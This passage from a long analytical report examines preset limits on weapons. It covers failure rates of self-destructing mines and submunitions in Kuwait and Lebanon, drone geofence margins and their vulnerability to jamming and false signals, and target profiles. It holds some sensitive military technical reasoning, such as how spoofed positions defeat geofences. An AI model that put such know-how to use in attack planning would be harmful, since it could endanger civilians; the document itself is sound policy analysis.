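Later evidence undermines some of the objections. Researchers recorded 137 incidents with anti-vehicle mines in the first nine months of 2015, which killed 232 people and injured 259. Civilians made up 54% of the casualties, so the mines do endanger them, but the figures, presented at the 2015 meeting in Geneva, don't show how many casualties a timer would have prevented. King told the same meeting that suitable electronics had become cheap and that armies could fit new fuses to mines in their stockpiles. The United States said it had already equipped all its anti-vehicle mines with both mechanisms. The military objection is harder to answer, because a state that relies on minefields to defend a long border may want them to last for years.

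### The exemption for target-seeking submunitions

Governments had more success with cluster munitions, which release many small explosive submunitions over an area. The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans them, but Article 2(2)(c) excludes some weapons from the definition. To qualify, a weapon must meet five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
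- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption is meant for weapons that avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the dangers of unexploded submunitions. The first three conditions address the area effects. A weapon with nine submunitions that each seek one target should make at most nine strikes. The minimum weight rules out the small bomblets that older cluster munitions scatter in large numbers. The last two conditions deal with submunitions that find no target or fail to explode.

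Article 2(2)(c) sets more preset limits than the mine rules do, because it restricts the number of strikes and how the weapon finds a target, as well as how long it stays dangerous. But "a single target object" is a loose requirement, because the article doesn't set a maximum error rate or require the sensor to distinguish a tank from a bus. It also doesn't require a person to watch the submunitions after release. The general laws of war still apply, so the commander has to judge whether the sensor is good enough for the place where the submunitions will search.

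A weapon has to meet all five conditions. A much more lenient draft before the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2010) would have allowed cluster munitions if an army could deliver them accurately to a chosen area and each submunition had just one safeguard from a list. Self-deactivation alone would have been enough, even though it leaves the explosive on the ground.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not apply to mines. A submunition designed to lie on the ground until a tank approaches is a mine, so for states that have joined the Mines Protocol, the looser rule in Article 6(3) of that treaty applies. Article 2(2)(c) of the Convention can exempt a submunition that searches for a tank as it falls, but only if it can both self-destruct and self-deactivate. The Convention sets no deadline or maximum failure rate for either feature, so the protection they give depends on how reliably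 manufacturers can make them work.

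## Did self-destructing mines and submunitions work as designed?

Most self-destructing mines and submunitions seem to have worked, but in war they left far more unexploded weapons on the ground than tests had predicted. The best evidence comes from mines that American forces scattered in the 1991 Gulf War and from the M85, a submunition that Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006. Nobody could switch these weapons off after release, so only the built-in mechanism could end the danger on time.

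### How the American mines time out

Every scatterable mine in US service can both self-destruct and self-deactivate, according to *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress.

The National Academies' *Current Types of U.S. Landmines* describes the designs. An artillery shell called ADAM carries 36 anti-personnel mines. After landing, each mine throws out three or four six-metre tripwires. A light pull on a wire launches a warhead that explodes up to 2.4 metres above the ground and can kill people six to ten metres away. The factory sets the self-destruct timer to 4 or 48 hours. Gator, a cluster bomb, drops both anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. The pilot sets their timers to at most 15 days before releasing them.

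*Military Operations* (2002), a study by the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, quotes the Army's field manual on how the self-destruct timer works. At launch the mine must receive two signals, one usually physical, such as the spin of a shell, and one electronic, which also starts the timer. After a pause that lets the mine come to rest, it checks its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail and explode immediately. The others stay active until something sets them off or they self-destruct, which happens at between 80% and 100% of the set time. A four-hour mine may therefore self-destruct after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

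A mine that never receives the electronic signal to start its self-destruct clock can't destroy itself on time. It shouldn't work as a mine either, but it still contains its explosive.

### 12 expected duds and 1,977 found

The Pentagon's mine office told GAO that it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground over 14 years, and that none stayed live after the tests. The office said self-destruction was 99.99% reliable and the battery back-up more than 99.999% reliable. With that test record, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one mine in 22,000 would stay live under the same conditions.

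In the Gulf War the US services reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines, nearly all of them Gators. If one in 10,000 failed to self-destruct, about 12 would have failed in the whole war. Conventional Munitions Systems, an American company that Kuwait hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield, reported 1,977 American mine duds in that sector alone.

| Type of mine | Reported as used in the whole war | Duds CMS reported in its sector |
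|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 |
| RAAM (fired by artillery), anti-tank | 432 | 746 |

The last row can't be right, because CMS reported finding more RAAM mines than American forces had fired. The Department of Defense pointed this out in its reply to GAO, and accused CMS of misidentifying ordnance and confusing the names of mine systems. The figure for ADAM is also suspicious, since it would mean that at least 43% of those mines failed.

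But even without the two artillery mines, the count contradicts the test results. It still includes 1,046 dud Gators, or 0.9% of all those dropped in the war, which is about 90 times the claimed failure rate. That figure covers duds in only one sector, although aircraft also dropped Gators around suspected missile sites in Iraq. The anti-personnel Gators had the most duds relative to use, with those in this sector equal to 3% of the total used anywhere.

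There are also reasons to trust the company's work. It employed more than 500 people, including about 150 retired American military bomb-disposal experts. Kuwait paid it by the area it cleared, so it gained nothing by inflating its count. The Pentagon's project manager for mines visited in 1992 and thought its methods and records thorough, and a later Pentagon report to Congress relied on the company's data. GAO notes that the Pentagon offered no alternative figures.

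Some Pentagon experts suggested another explanation, that American forces used many thousands more mines than they recorded. This is plausible, because the Army was unsure whether it had laid two minefields. It would explain the impossible RAAM figure, but not the number of Gator duds. For only one Gator in 10,000 to have been a dud, the services would have had to drop more than ten million, and they had fewer than 700,000 in stock worldwide in 1990.

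### Live mines and unexploded mines

Part of the gap is because the proving-ground claim was about mines that were still live after the test, while CMS counted all remaining mines, whether or not they could work as designed.

The number of mines that fail can differ a lot from the number that are hazardous. In a test of Volcano, a system that scatters mines from vehicles or helicopters, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Of these, 24 were duds that had never armed, and testers classed only one as hazardous. In Gator tests, 3% of the anti-tank mines and 5% of the anti-personnel mines that survived hitting the ground also never armed. If the same shares held in the Gulf War, around 4,000 Gators never armed, which is more than enough to account for those in Kuwait.

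The Army's field manual also gives a much higher failure rate than the mine office does. It states that no mines should remain after the set time, but also that 2–5% fail to self-destruct as intended. In the Gulf War, that would be about 2,400 to 5,900 mines, which fits the Kuwaiti count far better than 12 does.

So the mine office may have been nearly right that its mines didn't stay active, but wrong about how many would stay on the ground. Those duds may still endanger farmers and deminers. CMS staff treated them as dangerous and described what they took to be Gators exploding by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. In one test, an anti-tank Gator failed to explode when triggered but went off when someone picked it up and shook it. American bomb-disposal teams don't rely on the timer either. Their procedure is to wait 22 days before dealing with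 Gator duds, the longest timer setting plus a margin of about half, and then normally to blow them up from a distance.

Tests after the war found problems with the timers. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM anti-tank mines at over 7% with short timers and over 10% with long ones. The Mines Protocol's 10% ceiling does not cover these mines. The Army suspended one batch of ADAM mines after it failed a test. SLAM, a small hand-placed munition, did not destroy itself at the chosen time. The Army suspended its use and warned soldiers never to approach one that had armed.

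According to Army manuals, these mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5% and 15% come to rest on their edges. ADAM and RAAM mines don't arm unless they settle within 30 seconds of landing. In Kuwait, blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface, making them harder for clearance teams to see.

### Timers that other units didn't know about

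Even a timer that works protects friendly troops only if they know where the mines are and when they will self-destruct. In the Gulf War this information often didn't reach them. The Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, according to an Army review that GAO cites, and ground units manoeuvred through Gator minefields they didn't know about. Another Pentagon document described the locations and timer settings as nearly impossible to obtain and pass on.

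The services attributed 81 casualties to Iraqi or unidentified mines and none to American mines. GAO thought that American mines might have caused some of the 142 casualties from explosives that nobody had clearly identified. The Department of Defense correctly replied that there was no evidence for this, but the records were too poor to rule it out. Some commanders were already reluctant to scatter mines where their troops might later have to go.

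### The M85 in Lebanon

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet because older American submunitions often failed. It weighs 292 grams, and a 155 mm artillery shell carries 49 of them. The shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground and throws the bomblets outwards. A ribbon unfurls from each bomblet and unscrews the firing pin, and the spin the bomblet gets from the shell moves a slide into the armed position. A small hammer then lights a slow-burning charge. The bomblet should explode on impact. If it doesn't, the charge should set it off 15 seconds after being lit, usually five to seven seconds after the bomblet lands.

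Many armies thought self-destruct mechanisms had solved the problem of duds. States that stocked the M85 submunition cited tests with failure rates under 1%, and British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared these claims with evidence from the field. Its evidence from Iraq is anecdotal. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert there remembered two to four duds per shell, which implies a failure rate of 4–8%.

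The evidence from Lebanon is much better. The team identified 19 places where M85s had landed and examined six in detail. Israel had not released data on what it fired, so the researchers worked out the number of shells from the parts left behind. They could calculate a failure rate at three of the sites.

| Site | Bomblets from shells that opened normally | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
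| CBU 804 | At most 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, the three sites had 42 duds out of at most 392 bomblets, or about 11%. The sample is small, from no more than eight shells, and biased, because people reported a site only if they had found duds there. Still, this bias can't plausibly explain a rate ten times higher than 1%. If each bomblet had an independent 1% chance of failing, a shell would leave six or more duds about once in 100,000 firings. Bomblets from one shell can fail for a shared reason, so bad shells are more common than that, but finding 10% at all three sites would be very unlikely if the true average was 1%. The Mines Advisory Group, a clearance organisation, estimated only 1.5–3% at another site after a quick search, and expected a full search to find more.

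The study's funder and publisher both had a position in the debate. Norway's foreign ministry paid for it while promoting a treaty against cluster munitions, and Norwegian People's Aid, which clears these weapons, published it. But King and colleagues left out every shell that failed to open properly, which favoured the weapon. At CBU 601 Alpha they excluded three such shells, which had left 43 duds. Including those duds raises the failure rate for the whole site to 25%, which is the rate that matters to the owner of the olive trees there.

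### Why the back-up failed with the main fuze

The self-destruct charge in the M85 lights only if the bomblet arms, and it sets off the same detonator as the impact fuze, so it is not an independent back-up. If 10% of bomblets never arm, the charge can't destroy any of them, however reliable it is. King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before either the fuze or the charge is ready to work.

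Many of these failures left physical traces. Bomblets are nested inside one another in the shell, and as they leave it, the edge of one can crush the fuze of the next and jam its slide. Other bomblets had lost their ribbons or been damaged by collisions or by other bomblets exploding in the air. In some, the charge had burned as intended but the detonator had still failed.

Spin arms the bomblet but can also break it. Gun crews firing at long range use a larger propellant charge, which spins the shell faster, and Norwegian test firings showed that faster spin produced more duds. The bomblet therefore has to work across a range of forces that seems wider than its parts can tolerate.

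Soft ground and ageing, two common causes of failure, don't explain much about the failures in Lebanon. The ground there was mostly hard, the gun crews were professionals who weren't under fire, and the bomblets dated from 1990 and had been stored well. Old stock fired into mud or thick vegetation would presumably fail more often.

Testers usually fire submunitions onto hard ground, where the impact fuze nearly always works if the bomblet has armed. The self-destruct charge is then rarely needed, so a low failure rate in such a test reveals little about whether the charge works. Testers also plan carefully and avoid mistakes that tired crews make, such as setting a shell's fuze wrongly. King and colleagues concluded that there was no accurate way to check whether a weapon met a legal limit on its failure rate.

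Manufacturers sometimes quoted a still lower number for the M85, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which leaves out duds that have not armed. The same distinction complicates the Gulf War figures, but here there is direct evidence that unarmed duds can also be dangerous. Tests showed that forces like those of rough handling or transport could finish arming a bomblet and then set it off. In April 2007 a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 in her garden. Murray (2007) reported in *What A 'Safe' Cluster Bomb Did* that another exploded that September under Naemah Ghazi, aged 48, as she picked vegetables behind her house in Blida.

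The M85 had a significantly lower failure rate in Lebanon than the older American submunitions. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from self-destruction and how much from better manufacture. The number of duds matters at least as much as the failure rate. By one estimate, Israel fired about four million submunitions of all types into Lebanon, so even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds.

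### The argument over short-lived mines

The American case for self-destructing mines is that most of the suffering comes after wars, from mines that never switch off. Kozaryn (1996), in *DoD Plans to Use Self-Destructing Land Mines*, reported that Defense Secretary William Perry said that year that mines were terrible because they stay in the ground for years or decades after the battles are over. In DVIDS's *U.S. to Stop Using 'Persistent' Landmines After 2010*, US official Lincoln Bloomfield said that other armies and armed groups had largely caused the worldwide crisis by using long-lived mines and ignoring the rules.

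Clearance figures from Kuwait give some support to the claim that self-destructing mines worked as designed. CMS destroyed about 350,000 land mines in its sector, some of them from Iraqi stockpiles, and fewer than 2,000 were American mines with timers. The same sector held almost 118,000 duds from other American submunitions. The National Research Council judged the American mines "militarily advantageous and safe", meaning that they endangered civilians and US troops no more than other weapons of war do. It recommended keeping them if the United States stayed outside the Ottawa Treaty.

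That treaty, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, develop, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which it defines as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The ban covers mines with timers, but not anti-tank mines or munitions that a soldier fires by command. According to the National Research Council, the negotiators refused to exempt self-destructing mines because these still fit the definition, and because exempting weapons that mainly the United States and a few western European countries owned might have led others to demand their own exemptions. The United States stayed out after failing to get a transition period and an exemption for anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines. It also wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea.

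Supporters of the ban respond to the American case by arguing that a mine with a timer still cannot distinguish a soldier from a child while it is live. The National Research Council agrees on this point, and calls the inability to discriminate the main drawback of mines. How much it matters depends on the setting. Suppose civilians who have had no warning reach a tripwire at random times, once every two days on average. The chance that at least one of them sets off a mine is about 8% with a 4-hour timer, 63% with a 48-hour timer and more than 99% with a 15-day timer, although all three mines are "short-lived" in the American sense.

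The failures in Kuwait weaken the American claim about the years after a war but don't overturn it. A better timer would not resolve the objection about the hours or days when the mine is active. That would require either a very short timer in a place without civilians or a person who decides whether to fire. The National Research Council examined a system in which a soldier identifies an intruder before firing the munition. It concluded that the system would have significant tactical advantages over the old American mines without timers and would reduce civilian and friendly casualties, but warned that relying on an operator creates new vulnerabilities. The design included an optional switch that would let the munitions fire without the operator, and with that switch in use the system would not comply with the Ottawa Treaty.

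### Policy since 2020

American policy has moved back and forth, mainly on where the US may use mines with timers. In 2020 the Department of Defense allowed commanders to plan for using anti-personnel mines outside Korea if the mines could self-destruct and self-deactivate. It said these safeguards would prevent the mines from threatening civilians after a conflict. The Gulf War record does not support so strong a claim. Deminers in at least 28 countries have reported clearing American anti-personnel mines, including some of the self-destructing types, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. The Biden administration reversed the 2020 policy in 2022 and promised not to develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines.

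In November 2024 the same administration approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had joined the Ottawa Treaty, and described them as non-persistent. The United States last made anti-personnel mines in 1997, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, so any US-made mines it sent were at least 27 years old. A battery weakened by age makes a mine less likely to stay active too long, but may also leave it without enough power to destroy itself. Deminers could measure these effects if Ukraine recorded how many mines it laid, where, and with what settings, information that was missing in Kuwait.

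Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, have since left the Ottawa Treaty. Those still in the Mines Protocol are bound by its looser rules. The Pentagon reportedly loosened its landmine policy again in December 2025.

Lithuania has left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), Norwegian People's Aid rejects recent claims that better self-destruct mechanisms now minimise the humanitarian problem. It acknowledges that manufacturers, notably in Russia, have developed submunitions with new types of mechanism since 2008, but maintains that none of them changes the main findings from Lebanon. It reissued the M85 study unchanged.

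## Does a geofence keep a weapon where it was told to stay?

A geofence can be no more accurate than the weapon's estimate of its own position. With a clear satellite signal, a slow drone can stay inside its boundary if planners leave it a few hundred metres to turn. If an enemy jams or falsifies the signal, the drone may be far outside while its software still calculates that it is inside. Mines don't have this problem because they stay where they land.

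### From a polygon to a turn

Before launch, someone draws a polygon on a map and loads the coordinates of its corners into the drone. In flight, the drone's computer repeatedly estimates the drone's position, checks whether it is inside the polygon, and acts if the drone is at the edge or about to reach it.

To test whether the estimated position is inside the polygon, the computer extends a line from it in any direction and counts how many sides the line crosses. An odd number means the position is inside, and an even number (or zero) means it is outside. A line heading east crosses one side of a rectangle if it starts in the middle, and two or none if it starts to the west. Adding a minimum and maximum altitude turns the polygon into a box.

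A computer that ran only this test would react too late, so the software also has to predict when the drone will reach the edge. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous aircraft that must stay inside a four-cornered fence. The software reads the aircraft's position, height and speed, along with the satellite receiver's estimate of its accuracy. It has thresholds for the distance to the fence and the time left before the aircraft reaches it.

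At the edge of the geofence, the drone can turn back, disarm its warhead or destroy itself. Turning back saves the drone but requires working controls and somewhere to go. The small surveillance helicopter in *DesCert* (2022) has preset rally points it can fly to in an emergency if it can't continue its route or return home. A disarmed drone can still hurt someone when it crashes. The pieces of a drone that destroys itself keep moving forward as they fall. If it breaks up at 50 metres per second and a height of 300 metres, they could travel about 390 metres before landing, ignoring air resistance.

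A fence can restrict where a weapon goes or where it fires, and one restriction does not guarantee the other. A drone fenced out of a neighbouring country could still fire a missile at something several kilometres inside it. A fence on firing depends on the target's position, so the drone must measure the direction and distance to the target as well as its own position. This kind of fence lets the drone fly over friendly territory, with its weapons locked, to reach the zone where it may attack. A loitering munition attacks by diving into its target, so the two fences have nearly the same effect. It could still follow a moving vehicle over the line if the software checked the vehicle's position only at the start of the dive.

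### How wide the margin must be

The drone has to start turning before it reaches the boundary. The distance it needs is

margin = position error + reaction distance + turning distance

Suppose a drone flies at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) and has covered 60 km without satellite navigation. It has been estimating its position from its own measurements of acceleration and rotation, which is called inertial navigation, and the error has grown by 1% of the distance flown, to 600 metres. Its software takes two seconds to detect the edge and respond, during which the drone covers another 100 metres. It then banks at 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is

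r = v² / (g tan θ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and θ is the angle of bank. This gives 255 metres. A drone that approaches the fence head-on moves forward by one radius before it is flying parallel to the fence, so the total is

600 + 100 + 255 = 955 metres

The margin changes a lot with speed and with the quality of the position estimate.

| Situation | Position error | Reaction | Turn | Margin |
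|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s, satellite position good to 5 m | 5 m | 100 m | 255 m | 360 m |
| 50 m/s, 60 km unaided | 600 m | 100 m | 255 m | 955 m |
| 100 m/s, 60 km unaided | 600 m | 200 m | 1,020 m | 1,820 m |
| 50 m/s, 600 km unaided | 6,000 m | 100 m | 255 m | 6,355 m |

Doubling a drone's speed quadruples the distance it needs to turn. On a long flight without satellite navigation, though, position error matters far more than how well the drone turns.

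The margin also reduces the area in which the drone can fly freely. In a square of 10 km by 10 km, a margin of 955 metres on every side leaves about 65 of the 100 square kilometres. In a square 2 km wide, it leaves a patch 90 metres across, which the drone crosses in under two seconds. Commanders who want a small fence in a populated place therefore need a slower drone or better navigation.

Even 955 metres may be too little. That margin is based on still air, and a wind of 15 metres per second blowing towards the fence would add about 160 metres. It is also based on 1% being the largest possible error. If 1% is instead a typical error (one standard deviation of a bell curve), the error towards the fence will exceed 600 metres on about 16% of flights. To have the error exceed the allowance on only one flight in 1,000, planners would have to allow about 1,850 metres for position error alone,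 which would increase the total margin to 2.2 km. A drift rate is of little use for drawing a fence unless the specification makes clear whether it is a maximum or a standard deviation.

A geofence that limits where a drone may fire doesn't need to allow room for the drone to turn, but it still needs a margin because the drone may measure the target's position wrongly, the warhead throws fragments, and the target may move. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 200 metres during a ten-second dive.

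### What civil drones show

Engineers can make the software part of a geofence very reliable. *SAFEGUARD*, by Dill, Young and Hayhurst, describes NASA's Safeguard system for civil drones, which monitors and enforces rules set before the flight, such as limits on location, speed and altitude. The system runs independently of the autopilot, so a bug in the autopilot doesn't also disable the geofence.

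NASA also used formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification for every possible input. Testing covers only some inputs. According to Tech Briefs, the proof guarantees that Safeguard will detect possible violations of the perimeter. NASA lists a separate library of verified software, PolyCARP, for calculations with polygons. Such proofs are useful even for simple geometry. For instance, if the imaginary line in the inside-or-outside test passes exactly through a corner, badly written code may count two crossings instead of one and report that the drone is on the wrong side of the fence.

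But the proof covers only what the software does with a position, and the position may be wrong. It also can't show that the fence is in the right place. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) tested several ways of drawing fences, in simulation and with a real drone in a British urban area. It used data from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. A fence drawn from that data won't protect a school that is missing from the map.

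The biggest change in civil geofencing was a manufacturer's decision to stop blocking flights. The Chinese company DJI used to build no-fly zones into its drones, which prevented users from flying over places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its American apps would show these as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official aviation data. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* explains that the app still displays a warning but no longer stops the flight. DJI had made the same change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany in January 2024, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*, and other European countries followed.

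DJI's decision shows that a software limit lasts only as long as whoever controls the software wants to keep it, though it is not evidence that the fences failed technically. A supplier can replace a barrier with an on-screen warning without changing the drone's hardware. That warning would be useless on an autonomous weapon out of contact with its operator, because nobody would see it.

### Kill boxes and preset search areas

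Air forces already divide battlefields into kill boxes, which are areas that a commander opens for a period so that aircraft can attack military targets there without clearing each attack with forces on the ground. A kill box normally restricts pilots, who can still look at what they are about to hit. When a missile searches the box by itself, its sensor and software have to check the target instead.

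The British Brimstone missile can work this way. In its indirect mode, according to CSIS, the missile searches a preset area for vehicles the aircrew cannot see, using a radar that produces detailed images for its target-recognition software. The Royal Air Force (RAF) officer Mulholland (2006) lists the settings in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, including the target's latitude, longitude and altitude, and the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself. For a spread-out group of vehicles, an aircraft can release up to 12 missiles, each with a different search area based on the target position and the order of release.

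Limiting where Brimstone can search also tightly limits how long it can search. The missile cruises faster than sound, and at 400 metres per second it would search a 4 km stretch in ten seconds.

Mulholland reports that the RAF fired 22 Brimstones in trials in 2005 and 21 hit. This is good evidence that the missile can find armoured vehicles, but little evidence about whether it stays inside its geofence. Testing the geofence would require firing missiles into geofenced areas with no valid target, or with one just outside, and recording where each missile destroyed itself.

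The combat record doesn't settle the matter either. CSIS reports a hit rate of over 98% in Libya in 2011. By then the RAF had a version that could also follow a laser, which lets the crew mark a particular target, and it fired so many of these that stocks fell to single digits. In September 2011 British aircraft fired Brimstones in a salvo for the first time in combat, destroying seven or eight armoured vehicles near Sebha with no reported collateral damage. This is encouraging if those missiles did search by themselves, but it was one attack and the figures came from the British defence ministry.

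Navigation errors can shift a whole search area. The American LOCAAS programme was for a small munition meant to search 50 square kilometres by itself after launch from more than 100 km away, according to a summary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. If such a munition flew 100 km without external position fixes and drifted by 1% of that distance, it would be 1 km off. If the search area were a square, about 7 km on a side, a sideways error that size would put about 14% of the search outside the area the commander had approved, and the software would register no violation.

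### Flight 1812

Brimstone's self-destruct distance matters because a missile that finds no target otherwise flies on until something stops it. On 4 October 2001, during a Ukrainian air-defence exercise, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 was flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk on an international airway over the Black Sea, at 11,100 metres. A missile from an S-200 system near Feodosia in Crimea hit the aircraft, according to the investigation's final statement, quoted by Aviation Safety Network. All 78 people on board died. Yevhen Marchuk, the head of Ukraine's Security Council, conceded that the cause "could be an unintentional hit", according to ABC News' *Russian and Ukrainian Officials*.

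The S-200 is not an autonomous weapon. Its crew selects a target, and a ground radar illuminates it so that the missile can home in on the reflection. The accident is still relevant because the missile could fly more than 200 km, and nothing on board kept it away from an airway in use. A missile can leave an exercise area marked on a chart unless its range is too short or a device on board ends the flight.

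Flight International reported that the investigating commission found no fault in the aircraft and attributed the crash to "force majeure", a term for events beyond anyone's control. That is hard to accept, because people chose a missile with that range and decided when and where to fire it.

### Jamming and false signals

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal. The receiver usually detects the loss, and the drone falls back on inertial navigation, whose error grows as it flies. Software can handle this safely if its designers planned for it. If a drone has a 600-metre allowance for position error and drifts by 1% of the distance flown, it can fly for 60 km, or 20 minutes at 50 metres per second, before it uses up the allowance. It should then turn for home or disarm, even if it still calculates that it is inside the fence.

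False signals are more dangerous because they make the receiver report a plausible but wrong position, which it may also report as accurate. The software then correctly checks whether the wrong coordinates are inside the geofence. Formal verification doesn't help, because the software is doing what its designers proved it would do.

False signals could also make a drone calculate that it is outside the fence when it is inside. If it is set to destroy itself at the edge, it would then do so needlessly. A military that fears losing weapons this way may choose a milder response or a looser fence. Protecting people outside the fence therefore conflicts with keeping the weapon reliable against an enemy, a problem civil designers rarely face.

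A second, independent way of estimating position helps with both problems. If the satellite receiver and the inertial system disagree by 10 km after a flight of 60 km, something is badly wrong. This check can't catch disagreements smaller than the normal inertial error, but cameras can catch smaller errors. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russian drones can navigate using stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellites. If a drone could correct its position every 5 km, a drift of 1% would add only 50 metres between corrections. The method presumably works badly over open sea or fresh snow. Russia also adopted it to get drones through Ukrainian jamming, so navigation that makes a fence more reliable also makes an attack harder to stop.

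### Drones that strayed into NATO countries

The largest body of recent evidence on navigation errors comes from Ukrainian long-range drones that ended up in countries friendly to Ukraine. After a wreck was found in Estonia in August 2025, officials thought Russia had probably sent the drone off course by deliberately disrupting signals (TVP World, *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia*, 2025). The number of cases grew sharply in 2026, as Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński) describes crashes in Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia within three days in March, including one in which a drone hit the chimney of a power plant.

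On 7 May two drones flew into Latvia from Russia and hit a fuel depot 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty tanks and injured nobody. Höller (2026), in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, reports that Ukraine's foreign minister acknowledged the drones were Ukrainian and said Russia had deliberately diverted them with electronic warfare. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incident, and the prime minister announced her resignation on 14 May, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

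Ordinary drift seems unlikely to explain the Latvian case. The Russian ports are very roughly 1,000 km from Ukraine, so a drone that flew the whole way unaided with 1% drift would end up about 10 km off course. These drones were at least 40 km from any route that stayed over Russia. False signals, a wrongly entered route or a damaged control system would explain that distance better, although a cheap drone might drift by much more than 1%. A margin of 955 metres would have made no difference.

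Estonia has published the most useful count. Its defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days between March and November, and that six fell on Estonian territory (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Ukraine used thousands of drones against Russian targets near Estonia in that time. If it used between 2,000 and 10,000, then 0.4% to 2% of them crossed into Estonia.

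That range probably underestimates how often drones go astray, because it leaves out those that entered other countries or strayed within Russia. Estonian radars also detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and the authorities don't know when one drone, whose wreckage turned up in August, had arrived. The incursions were bunched, with an average of more than three on each day that had any. Some bunching is inevitable because Ukraine attacks in waves, but interference that affects many drones at once would produce the same pattern. On a single night in November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

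The causes are less certain than some headlines suggest. Ukraine has an interest in blaming Russia. Herem saw no reason to doubt Ukraine's account that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonia, but said possible causes included human or technical errors in setting routes, as well as Russian air defences and electronic interference.

It isn't clear that any of the drones in these cases had a geofence, so the cases don't show that geofences fail. Estonia wanted a similar safeguard. In May Hanno Pevkur, then its defence minister, said that built-in kill switches could destroy a drone "remotely and automatically" if it left its course, according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). But jamming may cut the link that a remote switch needs, and a drone following false signals lacks the correct position that an automatic switch needs. A kill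 switch would work best against wrong turns and mechanical faults, when the drone still has a good position estimate. In other cases it would need a second source of position.

Some European officials wondered whether the drones were autonomous and had chosen the wrong targets themselves. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Schifrin and Kopelev in *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets* that the two drones investigators had examined were not autonomous. A drone with fixed coordinates that comes down in the wrong country hits whatever happens to be there. But an autonomous weapon whose target profile is fuel tanks could search for them in Latvia as readily as in Russia, which would make a strike on the wrong depot more likely.

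### Who enters the fence after launch

Even if the drone's position is exact, the margin is wide enough and nobody interferes with the signal, the fence has no effect on who enters the area.

Suppose a geofence encloses 5 km of road that had no civilians on it when a reconnaissance drone last checked. If 40 civilian vehicles normally use the road each hour, about 20 will drive through during a half-hour mission. In the formula for wrongful strikes, the geofence limits the area the weapon covers, but the number of lookalikes it encounters there still depends on the traffic. An ambulance that enters the area is in as much danger as it would be if there were no geofence.

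Planners can add stay-out zones around hospitals, schools and camps inside the geofence. These zones protect only fixed places that the planners knew about at launch, so they leave out a clinic that opens in a church hall an hour later and the families walking towards it.

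## Can a list of permitted targets replace a judgement about each target?

A list of permitted targets works best for objects, such as incoming missiles, that are nearly always military and produce sensor readings few other things share. It works less well for trucks, because the same model may carry shells one day and flour the next. It works worst for people, whose legal status can change within a second if they raise their hands to surrender. For targets between these extremes, the results depend heavily on what else is in the area.

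### From a type of target to a set of readings

Engineers build a weapon's target profile from something its sensor can measure, such as the pattern of heat from an engine, because they can't give the weapon the idea of a tank. Moyes contrasts this with ordinary artillery, where a person picks a place and a time, and the shell hits whatever is there. With a target profile, the person picks only the kind of thing to hit.

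Mines show why a target profile covers more than its designers intend. A common anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers but explodes under any weight above 10 kg, so a goat can also set it off. An anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150 kg. Its profile is narrower because fewer things are that heavy, but a school bus sets it off as surely as a tank does. Adjusting the spring cannot separate the bus from the tank, because the spring responds only to weight.

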